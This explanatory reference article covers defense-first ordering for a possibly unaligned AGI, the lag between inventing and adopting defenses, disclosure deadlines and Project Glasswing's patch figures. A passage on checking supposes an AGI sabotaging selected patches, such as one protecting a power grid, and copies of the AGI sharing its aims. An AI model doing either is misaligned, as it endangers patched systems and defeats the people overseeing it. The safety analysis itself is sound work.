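# The lag between creating a defense and its adoption, and what it means for doing defensive AI research first

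## Why defensive tasks would come first, and why a finished defense is not enough

Defense-first ordering is a proposed policy for using artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Under this policy, a developer gives the AGI research tasks that help people protect themselves before any task whose results would also help someone attack them. The policy matters most when the AGI may be unaligned, meaning that its developers cannot confirm that it pursues the aims they intend.

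A developer with such a system has reason to use it, because the AGI could do years of useful research in a short time and rivals may soon have systems of their own. But using it is risky. The AGI might answer dishonestly, for instance by hiding a weakness in a design that engineers then build. It might also give an honest, correct answer that does harm in the wrong hands. Checks for deception help with the first danger but not the second, and defense-first ordering is a response to the second.

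### True answers that help attackers

Suppose the developer asks the AGI for a list of the serious flaws in the operating systems and browsers that most of the world uses. The makers of those programs would want the list so they could repair flaws they do not know about, but a thief or a hostile intelligence service would want it just as much. Even if the developer means well, each flaw on the list stays useful to an attacker until the owners of the affected machines install a repair.

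Or suppose a government asks which biological threats the world's current vaccines, drugs and detection methods would miss. The answer could help a health ministry set its research priorities, but it could also help someone who wanted to cause an epidemic choose a pathogen. This is worse than the software case in one respect, because finding a software flaw often points straight to a repair, while finding a gap in biological defenses doesn't provide a vaccine. People stay exposed until someone develops a remedy, manufactures it and distributes it.

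Both requests are offense-revealing tasks, meaning research tasks whose correct and honest answer would give an attacker usable knowledge. The definition depends only on the content of the answer. An AGI's honesty doesn't protect against this risk, and a more capable AGI increases the risk because its answers are more complete.

It can be hard to recognize such a task beforehand. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on the timing of inventions, Sandberg describes how Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Military censors saw no reason to block publication of the work. American engineers translated Ufimtsev's book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. A laboratory that sorts an AGI's tasks into safe and dangerous ones would have to make the same sort of judgment as the censors, probably about less familiar material.

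Doing defensive tasks first only controls what people learn from the AGI and when they learn it. It does not stop the AGI from working out an attack that nobody asked about, so a developer would still have to contain the system by other means.

### From Bostrom's proposal to risk-sensitive innovation

The policy of doing defensive research first draws on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "differential technological development" in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage with commentary. Bostrom doubted that a ban could hold back a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that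 meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible.

Much of the case rests on what Bostrom later called the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will in time obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg tests this against the history of bans. Some worked fairly well, though none perfectly, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Others failed, such as the American attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, because people could copy code so easily. Sandberg finds that bans can work where a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail where it is light, cheap and in demand,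 and few dangerous things are lighter than a written list of software flaws. Nielsen still thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, and points out that house locks are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

Twenty years later, the preprint *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and two colleagues, 2022) expanded the idea for people who fund and regulate research. Its model was climate policy, where governments have advanced low-emission technology to limit the harm from fossil fuels. *Science and Public Policy* published the paper in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*, its new name for the approach. The approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to others. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

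They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which Sandberg's chapter defines and illustrates. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as when a power plant captures its carbon emissions. Defensive technologies lower the risk without changing the risky technology. Sandberg's examples are the seat belt and the airbag, but both are parts of the car, so the line between safety and defensive technologies is not sharp. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less danger, as when clean energy replaces coal.

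The distinction matters for adoption because each kind of technology depends on different people. A safety technology protects only if those who own or sell the risky technology adopt it. For example, the companies that make synthetic DNA have to check the orders. A defensive technology such as a vaccine has to reach everyone who is exposed. A substitute has to win over the people who now use the dangerous product, who may be happy with what they have.

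In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the argument to AI applications that reduce catastrophic risks, such as tools that strengthen information security, screen for attempts to synthesize pandemic viruses, or detect new outbreaks early. They argue that people can speed up such applications by preparing data for them, building software around existing models and directing computing power to them. This might bring forward applications that companies already want to build by a few weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. When AI is improving fast, they say, even a small gain could mean that a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it counters.

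### Defense invented, available and in use

All of this concerns the order in which research is done. A developer who follows it controls when a result is finished. But the result protects people only once those at risk are using it, and the developer has almost no control over when that happens.

Bostrom originally distinguished between developing a defense and deploying it. For nanotechnology, he wanted defenses "deployed" before many independent powers had the means of attack, and he described a period of vulnerability that ran from the development of the weapon to the deployment of the defense. *Differential technological development*, an online compilation of his statements, includes both his 2002 advice about speeding or slowing the "implementation" of technologies and the 2019 wording, which replaces "implementation" with "development". Perhaps Bostrom meant nothing by the change,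 but a reader who starts from the later wording could easily mistake a finished invention for the goal.

Sandberg's vaccine counterfactual also depends on adoption. He observes that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and that this would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the New World. But someone would also have had to carry the vaccine across the ocean and give it to the people living there, because a vaccine that stayed in Europe would have protected only the sailors.

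"Defense first" can in fact refer to three different dates.

| | Software repair | Vaccine | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense invented** | A programmer has a change that removes the flaw | A candidate protects in trials | A method reliably flags dangerous orders |
| **Defense available** | The maker releases the change to users | Regulators have approved it and factories ship doses | DNA suppliers can obtain the tool |
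| **Defense in use** | Owners have installed it | People have received it | Suppliers check their orders with it |

How many users are protected depends on which stage of a defense developers wait for. Suppose an AGI designs a repair for a software flaw on March 1, the software's maker releases it on April 1, and the owners of 80 percent of the affected machines have installed it by September 1. Three developers who start an offense-revealing task on March 2, April 2 and September 2 can all truthfully claim to have put defense first. But no user has the repair on March 2, hardly anyone has it on April 2, and one in five affected machines is still open to attack on September 2.

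The third date, unlike the others, depends on a chosen level of coverage. Coverage is the share of exposed systems, suppliers or people that a defense protects at a given time. The adoption lag is the time from a working defense to its use by a stated share of those who need it. In the example, the lag to 80 percent is six months, so the defense must be invented at least six months before the offensive knowledge appears to reach that level in time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect a head start of only a few weeks for some applications, which would change the order of the inventions but leave most machines unprotected. The share that should count as enough differs from one threat to another.

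These authors do consider adoption. Sandberg lists "diffusability" among the properties that a protective technology should have: it should be available where people need it, fall in price and be acceptable to them. In a footnote, he also gives an example of slow adoption, the electronic locks that the United States began to put on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. The locks existed and the government had made them mandatory, but the armed forces resented them, so installation lagged for many years. Some accounts hold that officers set the codes to a row of zeros. If that is true, even installation did not guarantee protection. This ought to be close to the easiest case for adoption, because a government was giving orders to its own military about its most dangerous weapons.

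Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that the main obstacle to using an application will sometimes have nothing to do with AI. They recommend better interfaces, work on trust and reputation, and preparing important institutions to adopt new tools quickly. Those institutions may be slow to adopt them. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) warns that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that a widening gap would leave it unable to respond to the most serious dangers from AI.

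Adoption also requires more people to cooperate than invention does. Sandberg counts it as an advantage of protective research that one willing funder is enough, even if most others misjudge it. Forethought similarly stresses that a single group can often speed up a helpful application without anyone else's consent. This is a good argument about invention, but the need for cooperation becomes a disadvantage once the defense exists, because wide coverage requires each owner, supplier or health service to decide to adopt it. Many of them have never heard of the threat, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't acted.

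A different objection is that good enough defenses may never exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about strategies that rely on speeding up defensive technology, because the defenses would have to be effective in every relevant domain, against all weapons of mass destruction, which it calls "a very strong requirement". It does allow that the approach might avert some risks in practice. Adoption makes the requirement stronger still, since a defense that works in every domain must also reach nearly everyone whom an attack could hit. But a developer deciding on a single offense-revealing task needs protection only against the attacks that the task's answer would make easier. That requirement is weaker, though for a vague or broad task it could be almost as strong as the original.

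### Defensive tasks that are themselves offense-revealing

Defensive and offense-revealing tasks overlap, although the argument so far has treated them as separate. A task meant for defense can have an answer that also helps an attacker. For example, a programmer who finds a flaw in order to fix it also learns what to attack.

Other defensive work reveals very little that would help an attacker. Sandberg's example of developing technologies in a good order is encryption that will withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of the codes now in use. The designers can publish everything about the new encryption without helping an eavesdropper. The same may be largely true of cheaper respirators and better ventilation, which work against many airborne diseases and can be developed without listing the most dangerous ones. For research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order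 to study them, Sandberg suggests promoting universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogen. A developer with a possibly unaligned AGI has reason to start with broad defenses like these, though they would still have to reach people.

Another reason sorting tasks by purpose alone is unreliable is that defensive technologies can also help attackers. Nielsen gives several examples. Many analysts of the American "Star Wars" program thought its missile shield would make a first strike more likely, because the country behind the shield would have less to fear from retaliation. The same vaccine can work as a defense or as part of a weapon, depending on whether everyone can get it. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often find it obvious how to classify a technology, yet disagree on the answer. He recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess each line of work.

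Doing defensive tasks first doesn't help when the same task serves both defense and attack. A search for unknown flaws produces the means of attack on the same day as the means of repair, before any machine has been repaired. The developer can postpone the search, or run it and limit who sees the results. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes graded limits of this kind for AI with cyber capabilities. Developers would spread lower-risk capabilities among strategically important defenders, control the distribution of medium-risk ones, and give the riskiest only to selected defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a current example of selective access. Even the strictest level of the IAPS scheme should leave defenders with an advantage, but they can use it only by getting repairs onto machines that mostly belong to other people.

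## The steps from a working defense to wide coverage

A defense goes through six steps before it protects most of the people who need it: design, verification, production or release, distribution, installation or uptake, and upkeep. Different people control each step. A vaccine or a tool for screening DNA orders goes through the same steps as software, but most of the evidence below comes from software, where AI systems already write many fixes.

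### Design

Researchers do the design work, and an AGI could do much of it for them. For software patches, this step is already cheap. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. They also gave the 63 flaws from the final to two AI tools, the coding agent Claude Code and a simpler patch-writing agent. Each tool correctly repaired about half of them, and the model fees were about $120 for one tool and $222 for the other. Seven flaws went unrepaired by both tools and every system in the contest. Four of these were infinite loops, which give a patch writer few clues about their cause.

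More AI labor clearly shortens this step. It may help less with a vaccine, whose designers need laboratory results as well as ideas.

### Verification

Someone other than the designer then has to establish that the defense works and does no damage. For software, this is usually a maintainer, who looks after the program, or an outside security firm. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, checking the patches took one person-week for each tool. Automatic checks rebuilt the program, replayed the input that had triggered the flaw and ran the program's functional tests. Experts then read the patches that passed these checks and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57 to be wrong. Some patches for infinite loops capped the number of repetitions but left the cause in place. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors at edges.

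In *PatchBench* (2026), a set of 213 repair tasks from 32 real projects, agents passed less often as the checks became stricter. The three best agents passed more than 97 percent of the time when tested against a single attack input, and 75 to 82 percent of the time against several. They passed only about half the time when the check also covered whether the program still behaved as intended. According to *DeepDiff* (2026), part of the reason is that a project's existing tests may never run the code that a patch changes.

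AI can do some of the checking. The more accurate systems in the DARPA contest got their error rate down to between 16 and 21 percent by trying several attack inputs, bombarding the patched program with random data, or having a language model criticize the patch. That rate is still high for code that will run on millions of machines, and companies keep people in charge of approval. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning service in which a human must approve every patch. Human review also limits an earlier step, confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company's reviewers had examined about 6,000.

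### Why a possibly unaligned designer makes checking slower

The errors in these studies were presumably accidental. A reviewer who inspects a random sample of patches with accidental errors can estimate how many of the others are bad. That estimate is unreliable if a possibly unaligned AGI wrote the patches, because it might sabotage particular ones. It could write 999 sound patches and put a weakness in the one that protects a power grid, in a place it expects no test to cover.

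The AGI's own tests and explanations are therefore poor evidence that its patch is safe. Approval from a second copy of the AGI is also poor evidence, because the copy may have the same aims. The developer needs people or unrelated AI models to write new tests, has to keep those tests from the AGI, and should examine every important patch instead of a sample. This adds work to a step that is already short of people, and the AGI cannot make up the shortage.

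How much work checking adds depends on the defense. In October 2026 the maintainers of Linux fixed a serious flaw in how its kernel, the core of the operating system, opens network connections. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the fix changed four lines, so that the kernel waits for all code reading a piece of memory to finish before freeing it. An expert can check a change like that without trusting whoever wrote it. A redesigned operating system is much harder to check, and a vaccine needs trials in people, which take time however many researchers are available. A developer might sensibly ask the AGI for defenses that are easy to verify, even when it could design better ones.

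Waiting is risky too, because attackers may find the same flaws. Canonical, which makes the Linux system Ubuntu, has tried a compromise. Ubuntu's *New Edge archive offers opt-in AI-driven security remediation and backports* describes a system named Surge, in which competing models write patches and a separate panel of models judges them. Customers can choose to install the resulting patches early, but Canonical keeps them out of its standard updates until people have validated them. This is reasonable when the danger is an ordinary bug, which customers can look for in their own tests. It would be less reasonable if a possibly unaligned AGI wrote the patches, because few customers could find a weakness that a capable designer had hidden.

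### Production, release and distribution

A program's maintainers decide when to release a fix, and many of them are volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's program for finding flaws in important software, says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

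By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. The true share is probably higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Poor reports also use up maintainers' time. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by the security company VulnCheck, the maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl rejected 19 of 34 reports that no human had reviewed beforehand.

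Companies release fixes faster when they repair their own code. Customers of one Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, largely because they did not have to go through outside maintainers. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had shipped over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. More AI labor can therefore shorten the release step where the maker has staff to use it. Producing a vaccine or a respirator also requires factories and materials, and research labor does much less to speed up their supply.

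Distribution depends on intermediaries between the maker and the user, such as a company that packages Linux or a health service that delivers doses, and they can delay it. The kernel's maintainers had fixed the kernel flaw by mid-October, but the Linux distributors Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on October 31. Meanwhile, one researcher's scans had found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection used in a working attack.

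Much of this time goes into another round of verification. Ubuntu releases new kernels on a two-week cycle and spends the second week stress-testing each one on thousands of machines. AI can adapt a fix to an older version much faster than a programmer can, but a test meant to show that a system stays stable for a week still takes a week. The volume of fixes is also a problem. It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users* reports that Ubuntu's output rose from about 1,400 fixes a quarter in early 2025 to about 3,100 by mid-2026. Canonical also said that October 2026 brought almost as many newly cataloged flaws as all of 2025.

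### Installation and upkeep

Patch counts usually don't measure installation. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, "patched upstream" means that a patch has landed after the company sent its report. The term doesn't cover installation by owners, who still have to hear about the patch, decide that it is worth the trouble and often interrupt a service to apply it.

Everett Rogers, a founder of research on how innovations spread, identified five qualities that speed adoption. *Planned Behavior Change*, a University of Florida overview, lists them: advantage over what people have now, fit with their needs and habits, simplicity, visible results, and the chance to try it first. Defenses do badly on visible results because the owner of a patched server never sees the attack that failed. AI labor could help with fit and simplicity, for example by testing a patch against each owner's systems. But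 the owner still decides whether to install the patch, unless they have already turned on automatic updates.

Upkeep is the work of keeping a defense effective after people have adopted it. For example, Apple recently brought a set of fixes to iOS 18 for people who had not moved to a newer version. Old copies of software also need attention. According to Hackaday, a researcher who found a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, warned that many ready-made software packages people had downloaded might contain it. Anyone who starts a new system from such a package brings the flaw back. AI is well suited to this repetitive work, as long as someone remains responsible for the old systems.

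### A simple model of coverage

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Design, verification and release together make up an availability delay, during which the uncovered share is 100 percent. After that delay, the uncovered share is

u(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time since the defense became available, and u(t) is the share of exposed systems or people that it does not yet protect. The floor, f, is the share that stays unprotected however much time passes. The remainder, 1 − f, is the share that will eventually adopt the defense. The half-life of exposure, h, is the time it takes for the unprotected part of that remainder to halve.

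Suppose the half-life h is 30 days and the floor f is 10 percent. After 90 days, or three half-lives, one-eighth of the removable 90 percent is left, which is about 11 percent. Adding the floor gives an uncovered share of about 21 percent. After 180 days, the uncovered share is about 11 percent, nearly all of which is the floor.

| Uncovered share after | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 360 days |
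|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h = 30 days, f = 10%** | 55% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| **h = 15 days, f = 10%** | 33% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| **h = 30 days, f = 5%** | 53% | 17% | 6% | 5% |

Halving h halves the time needed to reach a given level of coverage, for example from 180 days to 90, but only removing the causes of f raises the final coverage. In software, those causes include machines that no longer receive patches. With a floor of 10 percent, the adoption lag to 80 percent coverage is 95 days, and coverage never reaches 95 percent.

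AI research labor mostly shortens the availability delay, but independent checking of a possibly unaligned AGI lengthens it again. If the checks take an extra 60 days, every figure in the table comes 60 days later.

A median adoption time is not enough to determine the floor f. In the example, half of all systems have the defense after 35 days. The same is true of a population with no floor and a half-life of 35 days, and of one with a 40 percent floor and a half-life of about 14 days. After 180 days, however, the share without the defense is 11 percent in the example, 3 percent in the population with no floor, and 40 percent in the third. Surveys that take the median only among installers are even less informative, because they leave out everyone in the floor.

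The model also has no term for upkeep, so it doesn't account for the uncovered share rising again when people let a defense lapse. Later measurements of real patching will show how well the curve fits.

### When adoption starts slowly

In this model, adoption is fastest on the first day. Research on new products usually finds an S-shaped curve instead, in which few people adopt at first, then many, then the stragglers. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* surveys the explanations. The most common one is that adoption spreads like an epidemic, limited by how fast people learn about the technology. Another is that firms differ, so the technology becomes worthwhile for some earlier than for others.

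The marketing scholar Frank Bass modeled the effect of earlier buyers on later ones in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested the model on eleven household products. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then the rate at which the rest adopt is p + qF. The coefficient p covers people who adopt independently of others, and q covers imitation. When q is zero, the rate is constant and the result is the exponential form above, with h equal to 0.693/p. This describes automatic updates fairly well, because they install regardless of how many other users already have them.

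Imitation matters a great deal for consumer goods. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, gives average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and of q between 0.38 and 0.53, so q is at least a dozen times p and sometimes several hundred times. If q is 50 times p for some defense, the floor is again 10 percent, and the half-life late in the process is 30 days, then 89 percent of systems are still uncovered after 90 days and 50 percent after 180 days. The exponential form gives 21 percent and 11 percent. The S-curve eventually runs about 170 days behind the exponential one, as if the availability delay had been that much longer.

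The exponential form therefore overestimates coverage when people wait to see how a defense works for others and an analyst takes h from the later, faster phase. If the analyst instead picks h so that the two curves match at the halfway point, the exponential form overestimates coverage before that point and underestimates it afterward. The slow phase is probably short or absent for a routine patch from a familiar maker, but it could be long for a new kind of defense designed by an AGI that people distrust.

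A long wait before release may also be a sign that adoption will be slow. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household products with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower p and reached peak sales later. This is only a correlation, and difficult products might be slow at both stages. But a developer who expects verification to take a year should not assume that adoption will be quick afterward.

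## Holding back offensive knowledge today: disclosure deadlines and Project Glasswing

Security researchers already apply the idea behind defense-first ordering to individual flaws by delaying the release of offensive knowledge. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details only after an agreed delay. This gives the maker time to write a fix, and may give users time to install it before most attackers learn about the flaw.

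### Deadlines count days, not protected machines

According to Anthropic, the industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had a similar rule from 2021 until November 2026. Software makers had 90 days to release a patch, and the team then withheld the technical details for another 30 days. Announcing the rule for the team, Willis (2021) wrote that the extra time was "intended for user patch adoption".

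Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a maker released a patch within 90 days of the report, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. A patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. A maker that missed day 90 could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. Otherwise, the team published the details while the flaw was still unrepaired and coverage was zero. Researchers threaten to do this because a maker with no deadline might leave the repair for years.

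Neither rule depends on how many users have installed the patch. In the coverage model above, with a half-life of 30 days and a floor of 10 percent, 55 percent of systems are still exposed 30 days after a patch and 42 percent after 45 days. If the half-life is 15 days, only 21 percent are exposed after 45 days. A researcher who follows the convention could be publishing in either situation and would need other data to tell which.

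### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero dropped the 30-day allowance on November 13, 2026. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that the team now discloses flaws 90 days after reporting them in nearly every case, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days later. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the new terms, which apply to flaws the company reports from January 1, 2027.

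| | Time to release a patch | Wait between patch and full details |
|---|---|---|
| **Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026** | 90 days | 30 days |
| **Project Zero, now** | 90 days | What remains of the 90 days |
| **Project Zero, from January 3, 2028** | 30 days | What remains of the 30 days |
| **Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027** | 90 days | About 45 days |
| **Anthropic, flaws reported from 2027** | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45 | 30 days |

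Project Zero's change gives some users more time to install a patch and others less. If a maker patches on day 47, its users now have 43 days before the team publishes the details, compared with 30 under the old rule. If it patches on day 83, they have a week. From 2028, a maker that needs two weeks for a patch will leave its users 16 days to install it. If the share of exposed systems falls toward a floor of 10 percent with a half-life of 30 days, 72 percent would still be exposed when the team publishes.

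Project Zero no longer considers those last days of secrecy after a patch meaningful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. A patch shows attackers which code changed, and language models can now turn that clue into a working attack so quickly that the team treats the time needed as zero, though it concedes that this is an imperfect model.

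Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched is also becoming less useful, because other people are more likely to find the same flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's program for rewarding outside researchers now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase could come from more people sending reports, so it is weak evidence about how likely any single flaw is to be rediscovered. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic, when announcing its new deadlines, also said it was seeing more rediscovery as models improve.

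Makers warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws. They also said it could push them to work on the team's reports before more serious ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In response, the team phased the change in. The researcher Marcus Hutchins still expects maintainers to burn out and give up, according to ITPro.

When developers do defensive research first, holding back offensive knowledge protects people only while nobody else can obtain it. An AGI developer far ahead of its rivals therefore gains more from secrecy than one with a lead of a few months. Releasing a software patch also reveals much of the offensive knowledge the developer was holding back, while hardly anyone has installed the patch.

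Anthropic's new terms include one exception that resembles a coverage rule. The company may wait longer than 30 days after a patch when deployment is "unusually complex" or the affected footprint is unusually broad. Anthropic gives no number for either condition and decides for itself when the exception applies.

### Project Glasswing as a case of defense first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a model called Claude Mythos Preview before any general release. About 50 organizations took part at first. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. This is the closest real case of putting defense first, because the developer had a system that could help both attackers and defenders, and gave defenders a head start.

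The match isn't exact. Searching for unknown flaws is an offense-revealing task, but Anthropic and its partners ran the search immediately instead of postponing it, and restricted who could see the results and use the model. Anthropic's stated concern was misuse by people, whereas a developer with a possibly unaligned AGI would also have to worry about the system's own aims.

Anthropic reported after a month that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

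### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

In the open-source scan, little of this knowledge had been used to protect software. By May 22, 2026, the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities. The table tracks the more serious ones.

| High- or critical-severity flaws, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model rated the candidate high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had assessed it | 1,752 |
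| Reviewers confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it, to Anthropic's knowledge | 75 |

The largest drop came before any maintainer was involved, because reviewers had reached only 28 percent of the serious candidates. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a review, so the 530 reports are not strictly a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unreviewed findings, 175 of which the model rated high or critical.

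Maintainers had patched 14 percent of the 530 serious flaws. The security project Openwall (2026) noted that, across all severities, the company's dashboard that day showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports to 281 projects, or 6 percent. The lower share is plausible, since maintainers probably repair serious flaws first and most of the reports had been sent without review.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in their 90 days, so more patches were on the way. The count also probably missed some unannounced fixes, which the company has to look for with Claude. Finally, its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

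Waiting for the first deadlines to pass did not produce patches for most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22. All of those reports were at least 90 days old by August 20. Even if all 629 patches on Anthropic's November 2 dashboard were for flaws in the May group, about 60 percent of that group still had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the unreviewed reports were presumably wrong and needed no patch, and unannounced patches would lower the figure further.

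### The shortage of maintainers' time

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so most reports should have led to a patch well within 90 days if maintainers had worked on them immediately. By November, maintainers had responded to 71 percent of Anthropic's reports but had patched only 12 percent of the flaws. Most of the drop-off therefore came between responding to a report and releasing a fix.

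The number of reported flaws without a known patch also grew, from roughly 1,500 on May 22 to 4,460 on November 2. Over that period, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about 3. These rates are approximate because the November figures also count flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity looked at the stage before this one. He estimated in June that Anthropic had sent its first 1,596 reports in about 60 days and would need around 2.4 years to work through all its candidates at that pace, though he acknowledged that many would not pass review. The rate since May, 21 reports a day, is if anything slightly slower than the pace he assumed.

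Maintainers have more time for other work when Anthropic slows its reporting, as some of them asked, but they can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and someone with a different model may find those flaws in the meantime. By contrast, when Anthropic began reporting Firefox flaws, a Mozilla researcher encouraged it to send everything in bulk without checking each finding. Unlike volunteer-run projects, Mozilla employs engineers who can handle that many reports.

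Anthropic now tries to agree with a project on a sustainable pace before sending it many findings, and attaches a candidate patch where it can. In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a security response team for critical open-source projects, with about 20 founding members including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Extra people could help more here than extra AI labor spent finding flaws, which mostly lengthens the queue.

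The growing queue matters for an AGI developer because it is offensive knowledge that already exists. Anthropic and the maintainers it has told know of thousands of flaws, and anyone who broke into the company's records would have a list of flaws to exploit. A far more capable system could find flaws faster than any existing group of maintainers could fix them.

### Can outsiders check the figures?

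The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that the program had uncovered so many flaws but led to so few patches. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could not show that claim was false without the missing data.

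Other organizations had tested the model by then. Anthropic's May report cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This result supports the claim about the model's ability, but not the counts of flaws and patches.

Before Schneier wrote, Anthropic had already said that publishing full details of the partners' findings would put users at risk until the patches were in place. It had also loosened its rules on what partners could say. Quartz (2026) reported in May that partners could now share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, as Tech Brew reported, that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality. The looser rules answer the complaint only partly, because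 each partner still decides what to publish.

Anthropic has also tried a technical solution, publishing a hash for each finding in its public ledger. The hash is a short string computed from the finding's full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that Anthropic had the finding on file when it published the hash. The method doesn't let outsiders check whether a flaw is real or serious while its description is still secret, so it doesn't settle Schneier's objection for those findings.

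Garrity's early search of the main international catalog of flaws, described by daily.dev, found 40 records that might be linked to Anthropic's researchers and only one tied directly to Glasswing. In June he found 27 fixed flaws on the ledger, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 public advisories. Anthropic lists identifiers only after a finding's disclosure window closes, which could explain much of that gap. He also found ten findings that were still undisclosed after the 90-day deadline, and several flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In at least one case, another company had found the flaw and supplied a fix first.

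The public record has improved since. The November dashboard counts 733 identifiers in public catalogs, though one flaw can have two. Overdue findings remain a problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that have passed the deadline. The extension keeps attackers from reading about unrepaired flaws, but it also weakens the pressure a deadline is supposed to create.

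Even less is public about the partners' own software. Anthropic surveyed a limited number of partners and said in October that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company believes the true impact was at least five times higher, but gives no figure for how many of these flaws the partners had patched.

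### What Anthropic required before a general release

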